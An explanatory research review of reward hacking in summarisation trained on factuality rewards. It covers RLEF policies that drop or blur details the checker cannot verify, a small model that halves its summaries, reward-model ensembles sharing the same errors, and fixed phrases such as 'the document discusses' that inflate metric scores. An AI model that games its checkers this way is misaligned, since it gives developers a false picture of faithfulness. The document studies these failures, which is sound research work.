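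The paper reports two trained versions of the 11-billion-parameter model. The lightly regularised version has an α of 0.1 and a sampling temperature of 1, and the strongly regularised version has an α of 0.2 and a temperature of 0.3. At a lower temperature, a model picks its most probable words more often. Because both settings differ, comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty. Roit and colleagues also varied the settings separately, and found that a smaller α and a higher temperature each raised the entailment rate.

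### Automatic scores after training

Two baselines used the same checker without reinforcement learning. The filtered model learned only from reference summaries that the checker accepted. The labelled model learned from all the reference summaries, but each training article began with a phrase stating whether the checker had accepted its reference. At test time, every article began with the phrase for an accepted summary.

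| 11-billion-parameter model | Entailed, by the reward's checker (%) | Q² | ROUGE-1 | Coverage (%) | Density | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.9 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 68.9 | 0.79 | 21.7 |
| Filtered | 74.5 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 69.2 | 0.81 | 20.7 |
| Labelled | 71.6 | 43.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 0.82 | 20.9 |
| Strongly regularised RLEF | 83.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 72.1 | 0.91 | 20.1 |
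| Lightly regularised RLEF | 94.7 | 54.8 | 41.8 | 75.0 | 0.98 | 17.7 |

The same checker supplied the reward and measured the entailment rate, so the rate's rise from 63.9% to 94.7% mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. The closest thing in the paper to a held-out checker is Q², a question-answering metric related to QAGS. Q² scores also rose, from 41.1 to 54.8, and they rank the five models in almost the same order as the entailment rate.

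Wholesale copying played little part in this. Density rose from 0.79 to 0.98, whereas the paper's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles have a density of about 5. Coverage rose by six points, but the hand-corrected summaries of Liu and colleagues had already suggested that removing invented material raises coverage. Multiplying the averages in the table gives roughly 15 tokens per original summary that matched the article and 6.7 that didn't. The lightly regularised model's summaries had about 13.3 and 4.4. The policy thus dropped about a third of the tokens that didn't match the article and a tenth of those that did, as we would expect if it mainly left out material that the article didn't contain.

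ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a summary shares with the reference, fell from 45.3 to 41.8. That would be a bad sign on a dataset with sound references, but XSum references contain a lot of unsupported material, so a summariser that stops guessing at it should lose some overlap. Dropping details that readers want would also reduce overlap, and ROUGE scores don't show which of the two caused the fall.

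The policy shortened its summaries much less when the checker rejected fewer of them to begin with. Roit and colleagues also trained on TL;DR, a dataset of 120,000 Reddit posts with short summaries, where the checker accepted 94.1% of the summaries before reinforcement learning and 99.4% after. Average length fell by 4%, compared with 18% on XSum, and ROUGE barely changed. Human raters didn't judge the TL;DR summaries, so it is unclear whether the 5.3-point gain reflects any real improvement.

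### Human raters against the checker

For XSum, three raters judged each summary of 100 test articles. They answered yes or no on whether the article supported everything in the summary, and marked the phrase at fault. They were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation. On this attribution test, the ordinary model scored 27.3%, the lightly regularised model 56.6%, and the BBC's own opening sentences 23.6%.

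The checker's figure rose by 30.7 points and the raters' by 29.3, so training on the reward made the summaries much more faithful. Almost all of the gap between the checker and the raters existed before reinforcement learning, since it was 36.6 points before training and 38.1 points after.

The result looks worse if one counts failures. The share of summaries the checker marked as unsupported fell from 36.1% to 5.3%, a reduction of 85%. The share raters marked as unsupported fell from 72.7% to 43.4%, a reduction of only 40%. A developer who saw only the checker's figures would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

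The table below combines the two sets of figures to show where the improvement came from, assuming that the checker accepts every summary that raters consider supported and that the 100 rated articles resemble the rest of the test set.

| 11-billion-parameter model | Supported (%) | Unsupported, but accepted by the checker (%) | Rejected by the checker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.3 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
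| Filtered | 31.3 | 43.2 | 25.5 |
| Strongly regularised RLEF | 39.0 | 44.2 | 16.8 |
| Lightly regularised RLEF | 56.6 | 38.1 | 5.3 |

With light regularisation, the share of rejected summaries fell by about 31 points and the share of supported ones rose by 29, while the share with undetected errors (the middle column) barely changed. On these assumptions, the checker accepted about half of the unsupported summaries before reinforcement learning (36.6 of 72.7) and 88% of them afterwards (38.1 of 43.4). The checker was the same, but training had removed most of the errors it could detect, so a miss rate measured on the original summaries would have been far too low for the new ones.

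The other two models did less well. With strong regularisation, the checker's figure rose by 19.2 points and the raters' by only 11.7, which widened the gap between them to 44.2 points. Filtering the data raised the two figures by 10.6 and 4.0 points. The lightly regularised model has the narrowest gap of the three, but it should have the widest if optimising harder against the checker caused the gap.

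The KL penalty may be part of the reason. It keeps the policy close to a model that had learned to guess names and ages. When the checker misses an invented detail, the reward does not discourage it, and the penalty favours keeping it. A lighter penalty lets the policy drop many details at once, including some whose errors the checker would have missed. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models, and the temperature setting could also have contributed.

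Chance could also account for some of the differences. The checker scored the whole test set, while the raters saw only 100 articles. The checker's 63.9% might easily come out five points higher or lower on a random hundred, but that is far too little to explain a gap of 37 points. The paper gives margins of about plus or minus five points for the human figures, but these appear to treat three ratings of the same summary as independent. The real margins could be nearly twice as wide. Even then, the 29-point rise is too large to be chance, though the strongly regularised model's gap is only 7.5 points wider, and that difference may be noise.

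### Names and job titles that the checker let through

Strict raters could produce a gap like this on their own. All three raters agreed on attribution in only 60% of cases, and a checker that passes anything above a probability of 0.5 is bound to be more lenient than people who have been told to object to any slight deviation. Roit and colleagues therefore looked at the phrases that raters had marked in the lightly regularised model's summaries. A majority of raters had rejected 39 of the 100. (The 56.6% figure averages individual ratings, so it differs a little from the 61% that a majority vote gives.)

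Of the 39 summaries, 28 contained what the paper calls a local hallucination, usually a personal name, number, place or role that wasn't in the article. Another five contradicted the article, and five contained major inventions. The paper's categories add up to 38, so one summary is unaccounted for. Most of the faults are small additions, but a rater who objected to them was still applying the definition of faithfulness correctly.

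In the paper's example, an article mentions a man called Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary describes him as the Irish ambassador. According to Roit and colleagues, the description was accurate, so it is what Maynez and colleagues call a factual hallucination, but it is still unfaithful to the article.

The checker had accepted most of these additions. This fits its rejection rate of about 5% across the test set. At that rate, it would have rejected about five of these 100 summaries and so accepted at least 34 of the 39 that raters rejected. Roit and colleagues suspect that the checker's background knowledge interferes with how it compares a summary with the article. O'Malley may have appeared in its pretraining data, and it may have treated the title as supported because it is true. Ramprasad and Wallace raised the same concern about prompted judges.

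The policy and the checker were both 11-billion-parameter T5 models, which may have made this worse. They had presumably learned many of the same facts in pretraining, so if the policy recalled a title, the checker was likely to recall it too. A checker from another model family might have caught more of these cases, although both models would probably have learned any well-known fact.

Roit and colleagues note in their limitations section that their policies cannot improve on errors the reward fails to detect. This limitation differs from reward hacking in the usual sense. The 100 rated summaries give little sign that the policy learned new ways to exploit the checker. It seems mostly to have kept a bad tendency it already had, which the checker didn't penalise and the score of 94.7% doesn't reflect.

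### Dropped details and vaguer wording

To see how the strongly regularised model was earning its reward, Roit and colleagues followed its summaries of 200 validation articles through training and compared versions 4,000 steps apart. They then examined 60 articles for which the checker's verdict had changed between consecutive versions. Most changed only once, from rejected to accepted. The summary usually kept its main verb and main participants, which made the edits easy to classify. Some summaries count in more than one row.

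| Change | Summaries (of 60) | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Detail dropped | 27 | Two people arrested on suspicion of manslaughter become two people arrested |
| Claim replaced | 16 | An official who says Boko Haram is no longer a threat now denies that it carried out a mosque attack |
| Detail made more general | 13 | Astronauts who landed in Florida have now returned to Earth |
| Name or other participant replaced | 8 | The Bolton Wanderers manager swore at fans with a different colleague |

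Dropping a detail was by far the most common change. Making a detail more general has a similar effect, since "returned to Earth" is true wherever the astronauts landed. Both changes leave less for the checker to flag, and the policy can make them without learning what is in the article. Replacing a claim is the only common change that could mean the policy had processed the article more accurately, and it accounts for about a quarter of the summaries.

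The flips are changes in the checker's output. Human raters didn't judge these 60 pairs, so some of the new versions may be no more faithful than the old ones. The new summary about the arrests after a boy's death at a water park dropped the manslaughter suspicion, but it also changed the boy's age from three to four. The checker accepted it, so either the original age was wrong or the checker missed an error in the new one. The Bolton Wanderers summary is one of the rarer flips in the other direction, where a new name led the checker to reject a sentence it had previously accepted.

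Summaries became only about 1.5 tokens shorter on average with strong regularisation and four tokens shorter with light regularisation, so the lightly regularised model presumably relied more on omission. In their wider sweep, Roit and colleagues found that summaries got shorter as they weakened the penalty, and they attribute this to the policy learning to avoid inconsistencies by mentioning fewer details.

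The gain in accuracy doesn't appear to have made the summaries worse for readers. Human raters also judged whether each summary captured a main idea of the article (salience) and whether it left out everything inessential (conciseness). Salience rose from 61.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 78.0% with light regularisation, and conciseness rose from 35.0% to 61.0%. The strongly regularised model improved less, to 70.6% and 45.3%. Raters called the lightly regularised model's summaries fully comprehensible in 98.7% of ratings. That model also beat the BBC's own opening sentences, which scored 62.6% for salience and 30.3% for conciseness.

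The salience result is more persuasive than the conciseness result, because a policy that switched to safe but marginal facts would have lost points on salience. The rating guidelines allowed a summary to capture the main idea despite minor errors, so the gain can't come entirely from raters penalising unfaithful summaries twice. The conciseness question counted any detail beyond the key information as a fault, so a policy that drops details will score better on it almost automatically.

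Neither question would catch the loss of a detail that matters to the reader but isn't the main idea. A summary that reports two arrests after a boy's death could pass both questions, because it captures the story and contains nothing superfluous. But it omits that the police suspected manslaughter, which many readers would want to know. The raters never answered a question about missing information. This gap in the questionnaire is more serious because, in a later experiment on the same task, all five reward models tested accepted shorter, vaguer summaries.

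Testing on XSum also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Training on XSum's reference summaries had led the model to add unsupported details, so even cutting details at random would remove a fair number of errors. A summariser that starts out mostly faithful has fewer errors to remove, so the same cutting would lose more good material for each error avoided.

### The small model that cut its summaries in half

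Roit and colleagues repeated the training with T5 models of 220 million and 770 million parameters, using the same settings as the strongly regularised model. The entailment rate rose by a large margin at every size. The two larger models changed the length of their summaries only slightly, but the smallest ended up writing summaries about half as long as the references. They call this "hacking" the reward and suggest that large models are essential to prevent it.

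It offers two possible reasons. First, larger policies generalise better, so they may be able to satisfy the checker while still summarising properly. Second, the KL penalty discourages each policy from diverging from a starting model of its own size. A small starting model may assign a fairly high probability to a clipped, uninformative summary, in which case the penalty does little to prevent it. The penalty may be greater for a larger policy because its starting model may assign such a summary a lower probability.

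Roit and colleagues don't test either explanation, and the small model may just have needed a lower learning rate or a heavier penalty. They describe their main search over settings as one for the 11-billion-parameter model, and they used the same values at every size. Their results suggest that the collapse was avoidable. The 220-million-parameter model in their table of automatic scores averages 17.7 tokens per summary, and the checker accepts 79.9% of its summaries, up from 52.4% before reinforcement learning. Raters found 38.3% of a small model's summaries fully supported, almost the same as for the strongly regularised 11-billion-parameter model. Roit and colleagues report using a sampling temperature of 0.3 for the model in the table because training at this size was unstable. The temperature can't fully explain why that model didn't collapse, because the small model did collapse under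 the strongly regularised settings, which have the same temperature. The scored versions may be earlier checkpoints.

Later work gives some support to the KL-penalty explanation. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) trained a T5 model of about the same size on XSum with the same kind of entailment reward, but kept it close to a 3-billion-parameter teacher instead of its own starting point. The trained model's summaries overlapped more with the references than those from Roit and colleagues' method, and were more factually consistent than the teacher's. This is what one would expect if staying close to a larger model helps, but the test isn't clean, because learning from a better summariser should improve a small model whether or not it was about to collapse.

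Other evidence from summarisation points to a disadvantage for small models. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the dataset's own. Quality tended to rise and then fall as the models moved away from their starting points, and the smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately. Length also explained more of what the smallest model had learned than of what the larger models had learned. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity falls back on simple features of the data. In preference data that feature is usually that longer answers win, whereas under an entailment reward it would be that shorter answers win.

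In two studies outside summarisation, however, larger models exploited the reward about as much as smaller ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. Their true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between measured and true reward was nearly identical. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, with a weak judge scoring their answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that three stronger judges unanimously rejected started near 39% for all three sizes and rose by about 25 points during training, although the larger models gave better answers.

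In some settings, larger models hack their reward more. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that more capable reinforcement-learning agents tended to score higher on a flawed reward and lower on the true one. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar trend in a coding environment, where its measure of visible reward hacking was 0.48 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 for one with 14 billion. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not infer a general effect of size from such comparisons, because the models also differ in their training, prompting and tasks.

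These findings may be compatible. Writing less takes no skill, so a weak model can discover it as easily as a strong one, and it has fewer other ways to raise its reward. Exploiting a test suite takes some understanding of how the tests work, which larger models are more likely to have. If so, size would help against the failure Roit and colleagues saw, but perhaps not against subtler ones. Even large models can still learn to write too little. When Pham and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a support reward without a KL penalty, its answers shrank from 74 words to 14.

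## Five reward models that all accept shorter, vaguer summaries

A developer whose checker misses errors might try using several checkers. Suppose again that a checker wrongly accepts an unfaithful summary one time in five, so there is an 83% chance that it accepts at least one of eight unfaithful candidates. If five such checkers vote and their mistakes are independent, a majority accepts any given unfaithful summary 5.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the eight is accepted falls to 38%. Requiring all five to agree cuts that chance to about 0.3%. But if the five checkers always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 83% under either rule.

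*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this idea works for reward models, which score a policy's outputs during training. If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should stop a policy from exploiting any one model's mistakes.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task and size

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differ only in their random seed, which controls the initial parameters and the sample of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

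The factuality task is a smaller version of Roit and colleagues' experiment on XSum. The policy is a 770-million-parameter T5 that already writes XSum summaries, and the reward models are NLI models fine-tuned on ANLI, a dataset of deliberately difficult entailment examples. The second task uses Reddit posts from TL;DR and the same kind of policy, but its reward models learned from people's choices between pairs of summaries. The third task trains a dialogue assistant, also using human choices.

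Each ensemble has five reward models. In a pretrain ensemble, every member has a different pretraining seed, while the members of a finetune ensemble share one pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning. The combined score is the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the reward when the members disagree.

### Similar accuracy, different choices

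On familiar data, the 25 models for a given task and size are almost equally accurate, so a developer would have little reason to prefer one over another. The 770-million-parameter entailment models average 88.3% accuracy with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the 3-billion-parameter Reddit models average 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8.

The Reddit models disagree much more when they have to pick the best of many candidates. Two 3-billion-parameter models with different pretraining seeds agreed on the best of 64 summaries only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for models with the same pretraining seed. Chance agreement would be under 2%. Eisenstein and colleagues call the reward models underspecified, meaning that the training data doesn't fully determine how they should score unfamiliar texts, so their scores depend partly on the random seed.

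A developer who uses the same reward model to select summaries and to measure the result will therefore overestimate the improvement. Choosing the best of 64 candidates, rather than taking a single one, raised the selecting model's own score by 2.21. The same summaries gained 1.96 when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 when scored by models with different ones, about a quarter less than the selecting model's gain. Reinforcement learning on TL;DR also made the reward models disagree more about how to rank the policy's outputs, especially with a weak KL penalty. These comparisons cover the Reddit and dialogue tasks, so it is unclear whether the entailment models disagree as much.

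Ensembles depend on this kind of disagreement, and they did help on TL;DR. The table gives the average reward after reinforcement learning, measured by a larger T5 reward model that was not used in training. The ensembles here average their members' rewards, and the KL penalty's weight is 0.1 (stronger) or 0.01 (weaker).

| Reward used in training | 220M reward models, stronger penalty | 220M, weaker penalty | 770M, stronger penalty | 770M, weaker penalty |
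|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.40 | −1.78 | 0.76 | 1.43 |
| Finetune ensemble | −0.39 | −1.31 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| Pretrain ensemble | −0.37 | −0.82 | 0.86 | 2.04 |

With the smallest reward models, optimising harder lowered the scores the larger model gave the summaries. The scores fell about a third as much with the pretrain ensemble as with the single model. With the 770-million-parameter models, optimising harder raised the scores, and the pretrain ensemble gained most.

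The larger reward model was trained on the same human choices as the models it was evaluating, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on this data, to compare the summaries. Its comparisons also favoured the ensembles' results, but they showed more cases in which further optimisation made the outputs worse.

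### Shorter summaries under every entailment model

On XSum the ensembles helped only a little, and the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well. During training, the summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers under each of the five members of the pretrain ensemble and under their combined score. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the entailment models reward the same simple strategy of writing very little, so they differ too little for combining them to help much.

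We should expect all five reward models to accept shorter, vaguer summaries, because a source that entails a detailed sentence also entails any sentence that follows from it. If the notice about the footbridge supports "The council will close the Mill Lane footbridge on 3 March", it also supports "The council will close a footbridge". Five perfect checkers would accept both sentences and score the first no higher than the second. If a checker assigns less than full probability to the date, it gives the shorter sentence the higher score.

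Eisenstein and colleagues list the short summaries among the errors that all members of an ensemble share. On this task, though, the entailment models may be correct in scoring the summaries as supported by the source.

 

The evidence for lost detail is fairly crude. Some of the numbers that disappeared were presumably guesses learned from XSum, and a count of numerals doesn't distinguish those from numbers a reader would need. No human raters read the summaries. The larger T5 that evaluated them had learned entailment from the same dataset, so there is no reason to expect it to penalise omissions more than the others did. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the lost detail mattered, or how much more faithful the summaries became.

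The light KL penalty may also have contributed. Eisenstein and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.03 in the run where they tracked length and numerals. Roit and colleagues' lighter setting, an α of 0.1, is equivalent to a weight of 0.11. If the two rewards have the same scale, Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty was about a quarter as strong.

### Longer summaries under human preferences

On TL;DR, the same kind of policy learned to write longer summaries instead. They roughly doubled in length under the ensemble and also grew substantially under each of its members. In the human preference data, the preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, and much shorter than the policy's final summaries.

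The longest string shared with the source also doubled, which Eisenstein and colleagues take as a sign of more copying. But the summaries had doubled in length too, so that string took up about the same share of the text as before. The paper calls the measure a subsequence in its text and a substring in a caption, and only a subsequence can have gaps. A longer summary will almost always share a longer subsequence with its source, so the evidence that the summaries copied more is weaker than the evidence that they got longer.

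The dialogue assistant, by contrast, overused lists. About 8% of the responses in its preference data were lists, but lists made up roughly half of its outputs under the ensemble and under three of the five individual reward models.

Here the reward models do seem to be wrong about what people want, and in the same way, so combining them doesn't help. Suppose, as an invented example, that five reward models have each learned that longer summaries are slightly better, and add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every ten extra words. This makes little difference near the lengths in the training data. At 100 extra words, though, the mean bonus is 10 points and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the mean minus the standard deviation is still 8.6, and the minimum is 8. All three scores keep rising as the summary gets longer, so the policy keeps writing more. The ensemble would discourage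 this only if some members had learned that extra length is bad.

Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near a classifier's decision boundary but were overconfident about inputs far from the training data. Optimisation can push a policy to produce text that is similarly far from the reward models' training data.

### What agreement can't reveal

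Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical version of this problem. In a simple case of their model, each judge's score is the text's true quality plus an error $c$ that all judges share and an error $u_j$ of its own. When these errors are independent, the variance of the average error across $J$ judges, and the expected disagreement $D$ between them, are

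$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_j)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u_j).$$

An error that all the judges share increases the variance of their average score but doesn't change how much they are expected to disagree. If five judges have independent individual errors with a variance of 1, their expected disagreement is 0.8 with or without a shared error. A shared error whose variance is also 1 raises the variance of their average from 0.2 to 1.2, and adding more judges can never bring it below 1.

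A developer also can't measure the shared error from the scores alone. If every judge gives a vague summary 0.9, the summary may deserve 0.9, or it may deserve 0.6 and every judge may overrate it by 0.3. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling these cases apart requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions about the errors. For a summariser, the outside evidence could come from human raters who check for missing information as well as unsupported claims.

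Their experiments on real models are small. In one, a model that solved only 3% of a set of school maths problems wrote up to 32 answers to each, and five judges chose among them. The five together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and none of the more complex ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain mean.

### Checkers from different families

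The five entailment models in *Helping or Herding?* had the same architecture and the same fine-tuning data, so one could fairly object that they weren't very diverse. Developers can now combine models from different companies, but two studies from 2026 suggest that this adds less independence than one might hope.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 entailment questions, each labelled by 100 people. With $n$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors, the number of effectively independent judges is

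$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

In about half of those shared errors, the judges wrongly saw a contradiction. A factuality reward would penalise a contradiction, so these errors would not help a policy get an unsupported claim accepted. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so the judges may do better on clear cases.

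*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well newer models choose between two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another. Earlier work had found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, though *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found higher correlation among models from the same developer.

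Mixing strong and weak models made the judges more independent. A panel of six frontier models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, versus 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. Hossain and colleagues measured errors on fixed datasets, and a policy trained against such a panel might trigger shared errors that don't appear in those datasets.

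*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) trained summarisers on two more varied metrics, SummaC and SBERTScore. SBERTScore compares the meaning of each summary sentence with its closest match in the source. The summariser wrote a pair of similar summaries for every article. Ye and colleagues kept a pair only if both metrics preferred the same summary, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs, and then trained on the rest with DPO.

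They evaluated the results with AlignScore, an entailment-based metric not used in training. For BART on XSum, training on SBERTScore alone raised AlignScore from 61.9 to 71.4, and training on SummaC alone raised it to 79.7. Training on both gave 78.5 without the filter and 86.6 with it, so requiring agreement seems to have removed many bad training labels. Newer models had less room to improve. Llama 3.2, for example, went from 86.1 to 88.7.

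But the summaries also lost detail. GPT-4o mini compared summaries from before and after this training, on 500 documents per dataset. It chose the newer ones in only 39% to 51% of cases, and in fewer than half for seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Its main reason was that the older summaries contained more details. The prompt had asked for a concise summary without unimportant details, so it didn't obviously favour longer ones. Ye and colleagues consider some of the lost details unnecessary, but it is hard to say whether they are right without human raters. Neither SummaC nor SBERTScore penalises a missing fact, although they work quite differently.

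### Penalising uncertainty

Other work tries to estimate the uncertainty in a reward model's scores, usually so that uncertain scores can be lowered. Ensembles are still the most common way to do this, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares the available methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead trains one model to predict a range of rewards for each response, and uses held-out data to calibrate the width of that range. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) also replaces the single score with a distribution.

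These methods address preference rewards in general, and they could make omission worse with a factuality reward. Suppose five checkers score the sentence that includes the footbridge's name and closing date at 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, and all score the vague sentence at 0.93.

| Combined score | Detailed sentence | Vague sentence | Advantage of the vague sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
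| Mean | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The policy gains more by leaving out the name and date when the rule is more cautious. The scores are invented, but real checkers probably disagree more about specific claims, because there are more details for them to get wrong.

Stronger judges don't remove this problem either. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained models against lists of criteria, stronger judges wrongly credited fewer criteria. But when the criteria left out important kinds of failure, judges using the list preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

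Jacovi and colleagues' filter for responses that ignore the request partly addresses the problem. It lowered the tested models' final scores by 1% to 5%. Those models weren't trained against the judges, so the effect could be larger for a model that was. A summary that says only that the council will close a footbridge might still pass, since it answers a request for a summary.

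## Adding empty text that raises the score

A vague summary scores well because it gives a checker little to reject. A sentence that contains no information also gives it little to reject, and a summariser can add one without correcting its errors. Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether such additions raise scores on six factuality metrics.

| Metric | Type | Method |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | Question answering | Asks questions about both texts and compares the answers |
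| SummaC-Conv | NLI | Combines entailment scores for pairs of sentences |
| UniEval | Specialised model | A T5 model answers yes-or-no questions about the summary |
| AlignScore | Specialised model | A model trained on varied tasks scores the summary in parts |
| MiniCheck | Specialised model | A T5 model trained on synthetic pairs of document and claim |
| ChatGPT-DA | Prompted language model | GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gives a score when asked |

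Before adding any empty text, they looked at how much the metrics depend on surface features, such as word overlap, that a program can measure without working out what a text claims.

### Scores that follow surface features

Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network to predict whether people had judged a summary faithful. Its inputs included the share of the summary's names that also appeared in the source, the share of its words not found in the source, how similar the sentences in the two texts were, and how much shorter the summary was than the source. They used the network to sort a second set of summaries by difficulty. A summary was easy if the network's prediction was confident and correct, hard if it was confident and wrong, and medium otherwise.

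All six metrics separated faithful from unfaithful summaries best in the easy group. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv got much worse on harder summaries. The specialised models and the prompted model declined less in the medium group, but they also performed poorly in the hard one.

We would expect this if the metrics rely on surface features, because those features mislead on the summaries in the hard group. However, annotators' mistakes are also more common in that group. Suppose the network is always confident and is right about 80% of summaries, while annotators mislabel 5% at random. About 17% of the hard summaries would then have the wrong label, compared with about 1% of the easy ones, and even a perfect metric would seem to do worse on the hard group. Mislabelling can't easily explain why some metrics fell further than others, since they were all scored against the same labels.

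Durmus and colleagues, who found that two older checkers' scores tracked copying more closely than they tracked human ratings, define this kind of dependence more exactly. A feature is a spurious correlate if it correlates with human ratings on the usual evaluation data but not on a carefully built test set. A metric depends on the feature if its scores still correlate with it on that test set. In their example, every reply in a dialogue dataset is either professional writing or ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would appear to measure quality very well on that dataset, but would fail on one where all the replies are grammatical.

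Padding makes a text longer, so it may raise the score on a metric that correlates with length. On one dataset, USL-H, a metric for the quality of chatbot replies, had a correlation of 0.51 with reply length and 0.50 with human ratings. On a second dataset the figures were 0.36 and 0.32. A chatbot trained on USL-H could therefore score higher by writing more, whether or not the extra words were useful. On a third dataset, however, USL-H gave slightly lower scores to longer replies. Scores from another metric, which measures whether a passage from Wikipedia supports a reply, had a correlation of 0.51 with copying density and only 0.37 with human judgements.

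Durmus and colleagues also trained their checker without its penalty for encoding density. This version ranked 28% of the difficult pairs of summarisers correctly, compared with 59% with the penalty, so the improvement came from the penalty and not from the checker's newer language model.

Newer metrics have some of the same weaknesses. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) evaluated five recent metrics on 11 datasets covering summarisation, question answering and answers from retrieved documents. The metrics often disagreed with each other, and they were biased against texts that paraphrased heavily or drew on distant parts of the source. Training a summariser on a metric with these biases rewards copying from one part of the source.

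### Real corrections and harmless edits

A useful metric should give a summary a higher score when someone corrects an error and nearly the same score when someone only rewords a sentence. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace took unfaithful summaries from GenAudit, a dataset in which people had corrected each summary with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT model edit the summaries in eight ways that were supposed to leave the existing claims unchanged, such as reordering sentences, simplifying them or substituting synonyms. They only spot-checked these edits, so the model may have introduced a few errors.

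Only ChatGPT-DA reliably gave higher scores after a correction and similar scores when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. QuestEval's and SummaC-Conv's scores hardly improved after a correction. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to sentences that expressed the same meaning with a negation. For example, one sentence said that an author mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day, and the rewrite said that the author did not realise it was not on that day.

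One of the eight edits added text instead of rewording it. The GPT model inserted the source sentence least relevant to the summary. Scores rose sharply on all the metrics except QuestEval and ChatGPT-DA, in many cases by at least as much as for a real correction. The edited summaries still contained their original errors, along with an irrelevant sentence.

Some of this increase can occur without the checker making a mistake, because when a metric averages over sentences, adding one that scores well raises the mean. Ramprasad and Wallace accept that the inserted sentence is faithful, but argue that it shouldn't lift a summary above the corrected version. That seems right if the score is meant to measure how far a reader can trust the summary. If it is only meant to measure the share of supported sentences, the increase is correct, and the problem is that a developer would use that share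 as a goal.

### A fixed phrase that scores better than a summary

Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for text that would raise the scores without even repeating the source. They searched the top fifth of summaries under each metric for unusually common word pairs. The top 100 pairs included "the document" and "document discusses", which they combined into the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a full sentence stating that the summary agrees with the document, and varied its wording slightly for each metric.

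On their own, these phrases scored over 0.2 points higher than the original summaries under SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending one to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as a real correction did. ChatGPT-DA's scores barely changed.

The paper gives an example for each of the four metrics. Ramprasad and Wallace picked the examples by hand, so the increases are much larger than average. The last column below is the plain average of the two separate scores.

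| Metric | Original summary | Its score | Phrase alone | Summary with phrase | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| UniEval | Byte pair encoding has benefits for confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 came out in the UK on 29 November 2013 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
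| MiniCheck | Water has a "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

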